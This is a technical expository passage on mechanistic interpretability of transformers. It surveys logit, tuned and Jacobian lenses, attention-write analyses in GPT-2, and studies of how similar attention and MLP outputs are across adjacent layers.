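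With RMSNorm, the logit lens and direct logit attribution give the same top words for a write, namely those to which the write makes the largest direct contributions. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also adds a learned constant that raises the scores of some words regardless of the vector.

### Why early layers are harder to read

In a 24-layer model, the attention write of layer 3 can influence the prediction directly or through any of 43 later sub-blocks. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect, so it misses, for example, the role of the previous-token head in the induction circuit. That head's write provides a key for a later head, and the words it promotes have little to do with this function. Later heads can also cancel an earlier write, in which case the write's direct contribution overstates its total effect.

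The logit lens has an additional problem, because earlier layers may represent information in a different format from the one the output layer expects. Belrose and colleagues identify several reasons:

- Later writes need not average to zero, so leaving them out can give the output layer an unfamiliar input.
- The directions along which the stream varies most change gradually with depth, and often sharply at the last layer.
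- A few coordinates with very high variance appear in some layers and not in others.

These problems are severe in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 for an example text. In BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, its top word in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. The lens also systematically favoured some words. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's by about 4 to 5 bits, while the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

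### Lenses that translate between layers

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to correct these problems. It first translates the stream with a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$, learned separately for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

In the tuned lens, the vector stands in for the average of the missing writes, and the matrix converts a layer's format into the last layer's. Training adjusts both to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and had far less bias.

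*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses in a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. The table shows how often the top-ranked word was correct.

| Read after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

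At layer 3, translation recovers about 7 of the 34 percentage points that separate the logit lens from the full model. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from computation the model has not yet done, though a more flexible translation might recover more.

A trained lens might use information that the model doesn't use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most affected the tuned lens, then removed each one from the model by replacing it with its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model more, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

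*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study mainly of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the tuned lens less useful than the logit lens for examining internal computation, because it tends to "skip ahead" to the final answer when the model computes intermediate results that it doesn't express. This is compatible with earlier, more favorable findings, since the tuned lens is trained to predict the output and not to preserve intermediate results.

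The study's alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned translation with a matrix of average effects:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right].$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the stream at position $t$ affects the final stream at that position or a later one, $t'$. The average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand texts. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ leaves every vector unchanged. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens recovers meaningful words at depths where the logit lens does not. In roughly the first third of the model, even the Jacobian lens produces mostly uninterpretable lists. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses the method mathematically and also describes it as approximate.

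Other recent results also show that the plain logit lens is weak at earlier layers. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used it to look for signs of topics that researchers had trained into versions of a 16-layer OLMo model. At layer 7, the signal was no stronger than noise in all but one case, where it was about ten times weaker than at layers 14 and 15. Barez and colleagues add that the logit lens shows only correlations, so the top-ranked word may have no effect on what the model does next.

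### What an attention write is made of

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) used the logit lens to study how the parts of an attention sub-block contribute to its output. They mainly studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. Their prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "The capital of Norway is". The model answers only about 8% of these correctly and often continues with a function word like "the", so they selected 100 prompts that it answered correctly. They recorded the model's internal vectors at the step where it produced the answer.

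To compare two vectors, they took the 50 highest-ranked words for each and calculated the share in common:

$$I_{50}(x, y) = \frac{\lvert \mathrm{top}_{50}(x) \cap \mathrm{top}_{50}(y) \rvert}{50}.$$

Two lists of 50 words drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would share about 0.05 words on average, an overlap of 0.001. Random vectors read through the lens have an overlap of about 0.002, because the lens produces some words more often than others. Two lists that share five of their 50 words have an overlap of 0.1, about 50 times that of random vectors.

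Katz and Belinkov first read each head's result vector as words before applying the output matrix, placing its entries in a vector of zeros as wide as the stream. These words were unrelated to those of the attention write, the layer's output or the final prediction. When they first multiplied the result vector by the head's part of the output matrix, the overlap with all three rose with depth, apart from a drop in the last layers. The architecture would suggest this difference, since the entries of a result vector are only coefficients for the columns of the output matrix. Queries and keys, which the model never adds to the stream, showed almost no overlap with each other or with the values.

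Some heads in a layer contributed more than others to the meaning of the write. When Katz and Belinkov ranked heads by the length of their outputs, only the few highest-ranked heads shared many top words with the whole write. They describe the sub-block as a gate that selects which heads' meanings to add to the stream. Part of this result is arithmetic. If one head writes a vector of length 5 and another a perpendicular vector of length 1, the sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the first and 0.20 with the second. The empirical finding is that head outputs differ enough in length for a few to dominate. The heads with the longest outputs showed similar patterns in GPT-2 XL and on prompts not filtered for correct answers.

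Each head's output in turn depended mostly on a few earlier tokens. Values with larger attention weights shared more top words with the head's output. When the researchers ranked values by length instead, from the fourth layer on only the top one to three overlapped noticeably with the head's output. The prompts had at most 14 tokens, so a head had few values to combine. The pattern might be weaker in long texts, where a head can spread its attention over hundreds of tokens.

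### The capital of Japan

Katz and Belinkov illustrate these steps with the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". In one attention sub-block of GPT-2, the top word for the normalized input at the last token is "London", and the probability of "Tokyo" in the stream is below 1%. The top words for the two largest heads are "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". A value from the token "Japan" has top words that closely match the model's final answer. After the sub-block writes to the stream, the probability of "Tokyo" is 25%.

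The combination can produce a word that neither head ranks first. A word related to both Japan and cities gets a contribution from each head, so "Tokyo" can have the highest total. This is a plausible account of how the model produces the answer, but Katz and Belinkov did not remove either head to check whether the probability of "Tokyo" falls.

A write's own top word can be misleading. For example, GPT-2 small correctly continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In layer 10, the top word of the attention write is "John", and "Mary" comes second with a probability of about 2%. Yet after the model adds this write, the stream gives "Mary" a probability of almost 93%. "Mary" was already the top word for the sub-block's normalized input, so it could stay ahead without the write favouring it.

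### Does each attention sub-block resemble the one before?

In an appendix, Katz and Belinkov report "high semantic similarity between each attention sub-block and its preceding attention sub-block". The measurements they give for this compare each attention write with the residual stream before the update, the stream after it, and the output of the whole layer, but not with another attention write.

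The stream after the update and the layer's output both contain the attention write, so some overlap with it is unavoidable. The stream before the update is a better comparison. High overlap with that stream means that attention promotes many words that already rank highly, but those words could come from the embedding or any earlier attention or MLP write.

Two writes can both resemble the stream without resembling each other. Suppose the stream's top 50 words are 25 cities and 25 foods. One write shares the cities and nothing else with this list, and another shares only the foods. Each has an overlap of 0.5 with the stream, while their overlap with each other can be zero. In general, if $S$ is the stream's list and $A$ and $B$ are the lists for two writes, the only guarantee is

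$$I(A, B) \ge I(A, S) + I(B, S) - 1.$$

If two writes each had an overlap of 0.8 with the stream, their overlap with each other would be at least 0.6, but overlaps of 0.5 or less with the stream don't guarantee that the writes overlap at all. The bound also assumes that both writes are compared with the same list, but an MLP sub-block changes the stream between one attention sub-block and the next.

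Shared top words also do not imply a small angle. Suppose the output layer's scores do not depend on the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional stream. The writes (5, 0, 1) and (0, 5, 1) then produce the same list of words, although their cosine is only 0.04. If the scores are independent of only the first coordinate, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) can have different top words despite a cosine of 0.99. Real output layers don't discard directions so completely, but they are more sensitive to some than to others. The top 50 also leaves out every word that a write suppresses, and it counts two synonyms as unrelated, which Katz and Belinkov acknowledge as a limitation.

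The overlaps were low in the first four to six layers. The attention writes there may promote different words than the stream does, but the logit lens is also least reliable in early layers, so the low overlap is only weak evidence of a difference.

The results suggest only that, in roughly the last three-quarters of GPT-2 medium's layers, attention writes at the last token of short factual prompts tend to promote words that also rank highly in the residual stream. Testing whether each write repeats the previous attention write requires comparing the writes directly.

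### Predictions as gradual refinement

The overlap between attention writes and the stream fits the iterative inference hypothesis, which applies to deep networks with residual connections in general. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes the hypothesis as saying that layers gradually refine an existing representation instead of building entirely new ones. In a language model, each layer would then slightly improve a provisional prediction of the next word.

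Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues developed the argument in 2018 for image classifiers, and Belrose and colleagues applied it to transformers. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the prediction loss that results from applying the output layer directly to a stream vector $h$. If the updates are small,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{L+1}) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{j=l}^{L} (a_j + m_j) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(h_j).$$

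The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes each layer toward writing vectors whose dot product with the gradient is negative.

Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 6.9B with about 16 million tokens. In every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but they treated all the tokens of a sequence as one vector with more than eight million entries, and random vectors with that many entries would have cosines about a hundred times smaller. Even at a cosine of −0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The layers consistently improve the provisional prediction, but nearly all of what they write points in other directions and may serve later layers.

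They also removed one layer at a time. Only removing the first layer seriously harmed the model's predictions, as we would expect if most layers make small corrections. Both tests treat attention and MLP together.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that models substantially revise their early predictions. They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the final prediction. The model later replaced about 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine" and suggest that early layers predict common tokens because few attention layers have yet brought in context.

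The lens itself could produce this pattern. If an early stream vector contains little usable information, a tuned lens best matches the final predictions by guessing common words. Gupta and colleagues checked for a related bias by training a lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most frequent token. That token still dominated the early predictions, so an imbalance in the lens's training is an unlikely cause, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses these guesses.

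Their activation patching experiment does not depend on a lens. They took the stream at the answer position of a sentiment question and copied it into the same layer while Pythia 6.9B answered a multiple-choice question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. When they did it beyond a transition point, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The model evidently determines the type of answer partway through its layers, and the tuned lens had shown this transition at about the same depth.

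Some intermediate contents are steps in a computation rather than provisional predictions. In the Jacobian lens study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top words changed with depth from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven". They switched to the next piece of the word being copied only in the final layers. A tuned lens is trained to predict that next piece, so it might miss the arithmetic and make the process look like steady refinement of one guess.

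The vocabulary evidence indicates that attention writes help form the prediction as well as prepare material for MLP sub-blocks. Earlier research had shown that MLP writes promote words that later appear in the output, and Katz and Belinkov found a similar effect for attention in GPT-2 medium. But refinement need not be gradual for every word. In the example about Japan, one attention sub-block raised "Tokyo" from below 1% to 25%. Barez and colleagues note that when a model continues a repeated pattern, the lens may not rank any word clearly first until the last few layers. An attention head can copy the needed word from earlier in the text in a single step, even if most attention writes only strengthen words that already rank highly in the stream.

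## How similar attention outputs are from one layer to the next

Katz and Belinkov found that attention outputs overlap with the residual stream, but testing whether an attention sub-block repeats the one before it requires comparing their outputs directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention outputs from different layers tend to point in similar directions, while the combined attention and MLP outputs of adjacent layers tend to point in partly opposite directions.

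### What overlap with the stream includes

The stream at the input of layer $l$ is the embedding plus all earlier writes. Its dot product with the layer's attention write is therefore

$$a_l \cdot h_l = a_l \cdot h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{l-1} a_l \cdot a_j + \sum_{j=1}^{l-1} a_l \cdot m_j.$$

At layer 20 this sum has 39 terms: one for the embedding, 19 for earlier attention writes and 19 for earlier MLP writes. Only one of them, $a_{20} \cdot a_{19}$, involves the previous attention write.

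The same sum in terms of cosines weights each earlier vector by its length relative to the stream:

$$\cos(a_l, h_l) = \sum_{w} \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}\, \cos(a_l, w),$$

where $w$ runs over the embedding and all earlier writes. If the previous attention write is a tenth as long as the stream, it can add at most 0.1 to the cosine, even when the two writes point in exactly the same direction. If their cosine is 0.2, it adds only 0.02.

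An attention write's dot product with the residual stream can have the opposite sign from its dot products with earlier attention writes. Suppose $a_3$ has a dot product of 0.2 with each of the two earlier attention writes, −0.3 with each of the two earlier MLP writes, and 0 with the embedding. Its dot product with the stream is the sum of these, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A write that overlaps only with the embedding would have a positive dot product with the stream and a dot product of zero with the previous attention write.

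### Adjacent layers partly oppose each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues made the most extensive direct comparison in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026; earlier version at NeurIPS 2025). They added each layer's attention and MLP outputs into one vector, $c_l = a_l + m_l$, and computed the cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair of layers at the same token. They then averaged the results over about 100,000 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

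In five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the attention outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Typical values ranged from −0.3 to −0.15, and the lowest was −0.4. The similarities were most negative in the first two-thirds of the layers. Outputs from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively correlated.

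GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, might be the reason. Both GPT-2 and Phi-3 include it after their attention and MLP sub-blocks. The researchers did not test this explanation by training a model with and without dropout.

A cosine of −0.2 is a partial reversal at most. If the two layers' outputs are equally long, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one, and 96% of the later one's squared length lies in perpendicular directions. The average also combines two groups of cosines across tokens and layers, a large one that peaks near −0.2 and a smaller one that peaks near 0.1, with a dip between them at about −0.1. Patrawala and colleagues count any cosine below −0.1 as a correction.

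They compared this threshold with two chance baselines. For random vectors with $d$ entries, the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 in Llama 3.1 8B, where $d$ is 4,096. A cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero. But layer writes do not spread evenly over the stream's dimensions. In the layers where corrections were most common, 500 to 800 directions accounted for 80% of the variance, which makes large cosines more likely by chance.

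A stricter comparison paired one layer's attention output at one token with the next layer's output at a different token. This keeps each layer's preferred directions but breaks any connection that depends on the particular token. The cosine similarities had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about the same spread as between random vectors with 940 entries. The threshold of −0.1 was still about three standard deviations below the mean.

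The opposition between adjacent layers' attention outputs develops during training. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven checkpoints each of OLMo 7B, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B. After 5% of OLMo 7B's training, adjacent layers showed no consistent pattern. Negative cosines appeared in the middle layers by 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, and later became stronger and spread to more layers. The two OLMo 2 models developed in the same way. The test used only about 500 tokens of a programming tutorial, but because the pattern was absent early in training, the results suggest that the architecture alone does not produce it.

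Some tokens had many more corrections than others. In 100 long answers generated by Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 corrections across the model's 31 pairs of adjacent layers, while "sustainability" averaged 7.6. The marker at the beginning of the text had none. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had high counts, which the researchers attribute to their dependence on context. In a separate test on 2,000 long documents, the average count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

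The ranking of individual tokens is less reliable than these averages suggest. "Jul" and "Today", two of the highest-scoring tokens, each occurred exactly 100 times. They probably come from a fixed date line at the start of every conversation, which would make the 100 occurrences effectively one example.

### How a layer responds to the one before it

Negative cosines could arise because a layer responds to the previous layer's write or because both layers respond to something earlier. To distinguish these, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's write in the input to the next layer by factors from 0 to 2, then measured the cosine between the original write and the next layer's response. The response opposed the write more strongly as the factor increased, and the relationship was nearly linear.

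When the write was removed entirely, some layers instead added a vector in the same direction as the missing one, which resembles the self-repair seen in other ablation experiments. At very large scaling factors, the opposition began to weaken. Both results come from residual streams that would rarely or never occur in normal use.

The experiment shows that the next layer's output depends on the previous write. The researchers point out that the next layer may simply tend to remove some components of that write and leave others alone. The result does not require the layer to identify where the write came from, which would be difficult because the layer receives only the sum.

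They examined this with the Jacobian $J$ of a layer, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's write with respect to its input. If the input changes by a small amount $\Delta$, the write changes by approximately $J\Delta$. The symmetric part of this matrix, $\tfrac{1}{2}(J + J^\top)$, has perpendicular eigenvectors. If the change is along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the layer multiplies the component in that direction by $1 + \lambda$. An eigenvalue of −1 removes the component, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 0.5 makes it 50% larger.

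For each pair of adjacent layers, Patrawala and colleagues selected the 50 eigenvectors along which the earlier layer wrote most. In 50 cases with a correction, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and around 0.5, so the later layer cancelled some components and strengthened others. In 50 cases without a correction, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. This is good evidence that the later layer responds selectively, though the selected directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the variance in what the earlier layer wrote.

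An eigenvalue of −1 does not show that the model discards the information. The symmetric part of the Jacobian describes only what happens along the original direction, and the layer can add something perpendicular at the same time. For example, let

$$J = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of its symmetric part are −1. An input change of (1, 0) produces a response of (−1, 1), so the change in the stream becomes (0, 1), which is rotated by 90 degrees but no shorter. Some apparent corrections could therefore be a layer moving information into a direction that later layers can use.

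Patrawala and colleagues propose a different interpretation, "propose-and-reject", in which a layer adds several candidate features to the stream and the next layer uses context to remove the inappropriate ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. This hypothesis fits the selective response and the larger number of corrections in long contexts. However, Patrawala and colleagues did not identify such candidates in a model or test whether later layers remove the inappropriate ones.

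Normalization would not fully explain this pattern. Each sub-block receives a rescaled stream, which doesn't directly indicate the stream's original length, so layers might write too much and then compensate. But this would not explain why a layer strengthens some components. The pattern also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize sub-block outputs, and it is stronger in Gemma 2 than in the original Gemma.

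A layer can depend directly on layers that are not its neighbours. Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn, without letting the resulting changes spread further. In a few pairs of layers, the later layer depended strongly on the earlier one, and the two were not necessarily close together. When the effect is measured on later tokens, such pairs can indicate mechanisms like the induction circuit. A layer can therefore make important use of what a much earlier layer wrote, even if the average cosine similarity between their outputs is near zero.

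### Attention and MLP writes separately

When Patrawala and colleagues repeated the comparison for individual sub-blocks, attention writes had positive cosine similarity with one another, while MLP writes opposed earlier attention and MLP writes. The opposition between adjacent layers therefore does not extend to their attention writes.

| Earlier write | Later write | Usual sign of the cosine |
|---|---|---|
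| Attention | Attention | Positive |
| MLP | MLP of the next layer | Negative |
| Attention | MLP of the same layer | Negative |
| Attention | MLP of a later layer | Negative |
| MLP | Attention of a later layer | Negative |

The main text of their paper mentions only that MLP writes oppose "the preceding attention sublayer". An appendix specifies that this happens both within and between layers, and that attention writes also oppose earlier MLP writes. The researchers conclude that MLP sub-blocks do most of the correction, although attention takes part.

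Colour maps show these cosines, with no numerical averages. The colours stop changing at −0.3 and 0.3, so a cosine of 0.3 looks the same as a larger one. The positive correlation extends to attention sub-blocks in general, so it does not by itself suggest that the immediately preceding sub-block has a special role.

A small calculation shows how positive attention cosines can coexist with negative layer cosines. Let the four writes of two adjacent layers have length 1, with the illustrative values

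$$a_1 \cdot a_2 = 0.2, \qquad m_1 \cdot m_2 = -0.3, \qquad a_1 \cdot m_2 = -0.3,$$

and let all other products between different writes be 0. The dot product of the two layer writes is

$$(a_1 + m_1) \cdot (a_2 + m_2) = 0.2 - 0.3 + 0 - 0.3 = -0.4.$$

Each layer write has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the cosine between them is −0.4 / 2 = −0.2.

In a real model, MLP writes also oppose the attention write of their own layer. If $a_1 \cdot m_1$ and $a_2 \cdot m_2$ are also set to −0.3, both layer writes become shorter and the cosine becomes −0.4 / 1.4, or about −0.29. The cosine also depends on the lengths of the writes, and Fernando and Guitchounts found that MLP writes are longer than attention writes in Llama 3.1 8B. If the MLP writes in the original example were twice as long, with the same angles, the layer cosine would be −0.32. The positive attention term would contribute only 0.04, and the MLP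 writes would largely determine the result. The cosine between whole layers is therefore a poor measure of whether their attention writes agree.

These signs may also help explain why Csordás and colleagues often found negative cosines between sub-block writes and the stream in the first half of Llama models. An attention write can have positive cosines with earlier attention writes and still have a negative cosine with the stream if it opposes earlier MLP writes, or the embedding, strongly enough. Testing this would require measuring every term of the expanded dot product in the same model.

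### How a shared average can create similarity

A positive cosine between two attention writes need not mean that the sub-blocks compute similar things about a token. Each layer could add the same constant vector at every token, along with something unrelated that depends on the text. For one token, let

$$a_1 = (1, 2, 0), \qquad a_2 = (1, 0, 2).$$

Suppose two layers write (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) to the residual stream. The cosine between these writes is 0.2. If each layer's average write is (1, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are perpendicular. The shared average therefore produces all of the similarity, though it accounts for only 20% of each write's squared length.

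More generally, if the average write makes up a fraction $f_1$ of the squared length in one layer and $f_2$ in another, it contributes approximately

$$\sqrt{f_1 f_2}\; \cos(\mu_1, \mu_2)$$

to the cosine, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two averages. A contribution of 0.2 could come from identical averages with 20% of the squared length, or from averages with half of the squared length and a cosine of 0.4.

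Chance is a much weaker explanation, because the small cosines between random vectors nearly cancel when averaged over 100,000 tokens. A shared average has the same effect at every token, so using more text does not reduce its effect.

Constant biases, attention sinks and the similarity that Zhai measured between the value vectors of different tokens could each give a layer's attention outputs a common component across tokens. None of these ensures that the common components of different layers point the same way, since each layer's could be large and still be perpendicular to the next layer's.

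Comparing writes at different tokens would test whether a shared average causes the positive cosines. If it does, the cosines should stay positive when layer 10 at one token is paired with layer 11 at another, whereas they should largely disappear if they depend on what the layers compute about each token. Patrawala and colleagues made this comparison for whole layers and found a mean of −0.004, which indicates that shared averages do not explain the negative cosines. They do not report the same comparison for attention writes alone.

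The control for whole layers cannot replace a control for attention writes alone, because a whole-layer product combines attention and MLP terms. A positive product between the average attention writes could cancel against negative products involving the average MLP writes. The total could then be close to zero even if shared averages accounted for all the similarity between attention writes.

A complete test would also have to distinguish tokens in the same text from tokens in different texts. The averaging effect that Li and colleagues measured in untrained models can give all the writes in one document a common component that differs between documents, and subtracting one overall average would not remove it.

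### Measurements with the average removed

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) measures the cosine similarity between the residual streams of adjacent layers. It first subtracts each layer's average over the dataset, because the length of stream vectors changes from layer to layer. The vectors are still fairly similar, and more so in larger models, so a shared average is not the only reason adjacent streams resemble each other. This doesn't show whether attention outputs are similar across layers, since most of the stream carries over from one layer to the next.

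*Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) is mainly about shrinking models by sharing weights among several MLP sub-blocks, but it also measures how similar sub-block outputs are across layers. In a 36-layer GPT-2 model, measured on 10,000 tokens, the attention outputs of different layers were largely dissimilar, whereas the MLP outputs formed clear regions of high similarity. A translation model and an image model showed the same contrast.

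The measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the writes of two layers, with one row per token and the average row subtracted. In its common linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}.$$

CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the tokens in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale. Suppose one layer writes (1, 0) at one token and (−1, 0) at another, while a second layer writes (0, 1) and (0, −1). The cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs is 0 at both tokens, but CKA is 1 because the second layer's outputs are the first's rotated by 90 degrees.

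CKA also ignores sign. If one MLP sub-block always wrote the exact negative of another's output, their cosine would be −1 and their CKA would be 1. MLP writes can therefore have high CKA and still have the negative cosines that Patrawala and colleagues measured, although GPT-2 does not show opposition between whole layers.

The low CKA values for attention fit the shared-average explanation, since centering would remove that kind of similarity. But they do not rule out some similarity that depends on the token, because CKA can be much lower than the cosine. Suppose the centered writes vary equally in all directions, and each is the sum of a part common to both layers and an unrelated part. If the common part has 20% of the variance, the cosine is about 0.2, but with enough tokens CKA is only about 0.2², or 0.04.

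The positive cosines were measured in Llama 3.1 8B and the CKA values in GPT-2, so the contrast could come from the difference in models as well as the difference in measures. Katz and Belinkov's claim is based on the GPT-2 family, and the CKA result for GPT-2 is evidence against close repetition. If successive attention sub-blocks added nearly the same vector at each token, their outputs would have high CKA unless most of that vector were the same for all tokens.

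### Similar inputs

Adjacent attention sub-blocks receive nearly the same stream, but this does not explain similar outputs if their weights are unrelated. For example, multiplying one vector by two independent random matrices with thousands of rows gives two nearly perpendicular vectors.

*Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two untrained transformers. One was looped, meaning that it passed the residual stream through the same stack of 12 layers 64 times. The other passed the stream through 64 such stacks with independent weights. The vectors added by successive stacks were positively correlated in the looped model and nearly perpendicular in the other. These vectors include both attention and MLP writes.

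In an ordinary trained model, similar inputs can therefore lead to similar attention writes only if training has also made the relevant weights similar. The OV circuits of different layers would have to write some of the same information in the same directions. The weights need not match overall, because agreement in a few heavily used directions could make the average cosine similarity positive.

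Even a modest agreement can become large when writes accumulate. For $n$ writes of length 1, if every pair has cosine $\rho$, the squared length of their sum is

$$n + n(n-1)\rho.$$

If 32 attention outputs each have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, their sum has length 5.7. If every pair instead has a cosine similarity of 0.2, the sum has length 15.2. If this similarity comes from a single vector shared by all the outputs, that vector accounts for 20% of each output's squared length but 89% of the sum's squared length. If only outputs from adjacent layers are related, with a cosine similarity of −0.2, the sum has length 4.4.

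Wang, Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide how to scale updates in looped models. The length of the summed updates grows with the square root of the number of layers when layers are independent, but in proportion to the number of loops when weights are shared. They therefore divide each update by the number of loops. If attention writes in a trained model have positive cosines across the whole network, their total would grow faster than if they were perpendicular, unless MLP writes cancel the shared part.

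### Attending to the same tokens

Different layers might also write similar vectors because they take information from the same tokens. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models*, found that attention patterns are similar across layers. They tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on 100 everyday reasoning questions and 100 grade-school math problems.

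Researchers averaged the attention patterns of all heads in each layer, then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between layers. This is 0 for identical patterns and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 for patterns that share no tokens. Most pairs of layers had values of about 0.05 or less, and adjacent layers were especially similar. Individual heads were less similar across layers. Matching heads by their position in the layer gave an average of about 0.2, no better than matching them at random. When they matched each head with the most similar one in the adjacent layer, the value was below 0.1 in most layers.

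The heads' outputs were less similar across adjacent layers than their attention patterns were. Mu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between adjacent layers at successive stages of the attention computation. Similarity rose sharply when the model combined queries and keys into attention patterns, and fell when it multiplied those patterns by the values. Two layers can attend to the same word and copy different information about it, because each has its own value and output matrices.

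Attention sinks may also exaggerate the agreement between layers. Suppose two layers both put 70% of their attention on the first token, match on another 23%, and put the remaining 7% on different tokens. Their divergence is only about 0.05. But if the first token's value vector is close to zero, the layers' outputs depend almost entirely on the other 30% of the attention, and nearly a quarter of that differs between the layers. A comparison that excludes the first token would better show how often layers draw on the same content.

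Attention patterns in adjacent layers can look similar without being interchangeable. Mu and colleagues took pairs of adjacent layers in Llama 3 8B and replaced the later layer's attention patterns with the earlier layer's. In early layers, even this small change could make performance collapse. Later layers were much less sensitive, but math problems required accurate patterns in most of the network. To share patterns safely, the researchers had to train small networks that match up the heads and correct the remaining differences.

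### Features spread across layers

Several attention sub-blocks might each add part of the same feature to the residual stream. If they added it in the same direction, their outputs would have positive cosine similarity. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) gives some preliminary evidence that attention features extend across layers.

One sparse autoencoder received the value vectors of all heads in layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model, and two others received those of one layer each. These layers were chosen because they contained the clearest induction heads. At the same reconstruction error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. With the same number of active features, its normalized error was about 0.3 lower.

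One would expect a factor of two if nearly every feature appeared in both layers, since one joint feature could then replace two separate ones. The exact figure depends on how the researchers combined the errors of the separate autoencoders. They added the two normalized errors and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Two errors of 0.2 would give 0.28, whereas a plain average would give 0.2. Depending on how they normalized the errors, this choice may have favoured the joint autoencoder.

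The result also does not show that the two layers write similar vectors. A head's values are computed from the stream before the head combines any tokens, so a feature that persists in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 can appear in the values of both layers. And the joint autoencoder has separate output entries for each layer, so a single feature could lead layer 4 to write (1, 0) and layer 10 to write (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.

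Jermyn and colleagues also trained autoencoders on attention writes, which are more relevant here. They used these autoencoders together with cross-layer transcoders, networks that predict MLP writes from a set of learned features. Allowing the attention features to span several layers improved the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, and somewhat simplified the resulting diagrams of how features influence one another. The researchers regard this as "some evidence" for cross-layer representations in attention outputs, but ask readers to treat all the results as preliminary.

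Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual streams of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. Several of its attention sub-blocks could then share a task that a single sub-block performs in the shallower model. But the maps compare streams, not sub-block outputs, so they do not show whether those sub-blocks would add similar vectors or different parts of the same result.

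## What attention heads move between tokens

In a transformer, information from earlier tokens can affect a prediction only by passing through an attention head at some layer. Experiments are needed to determine which information moves, at which layers and through which heads.

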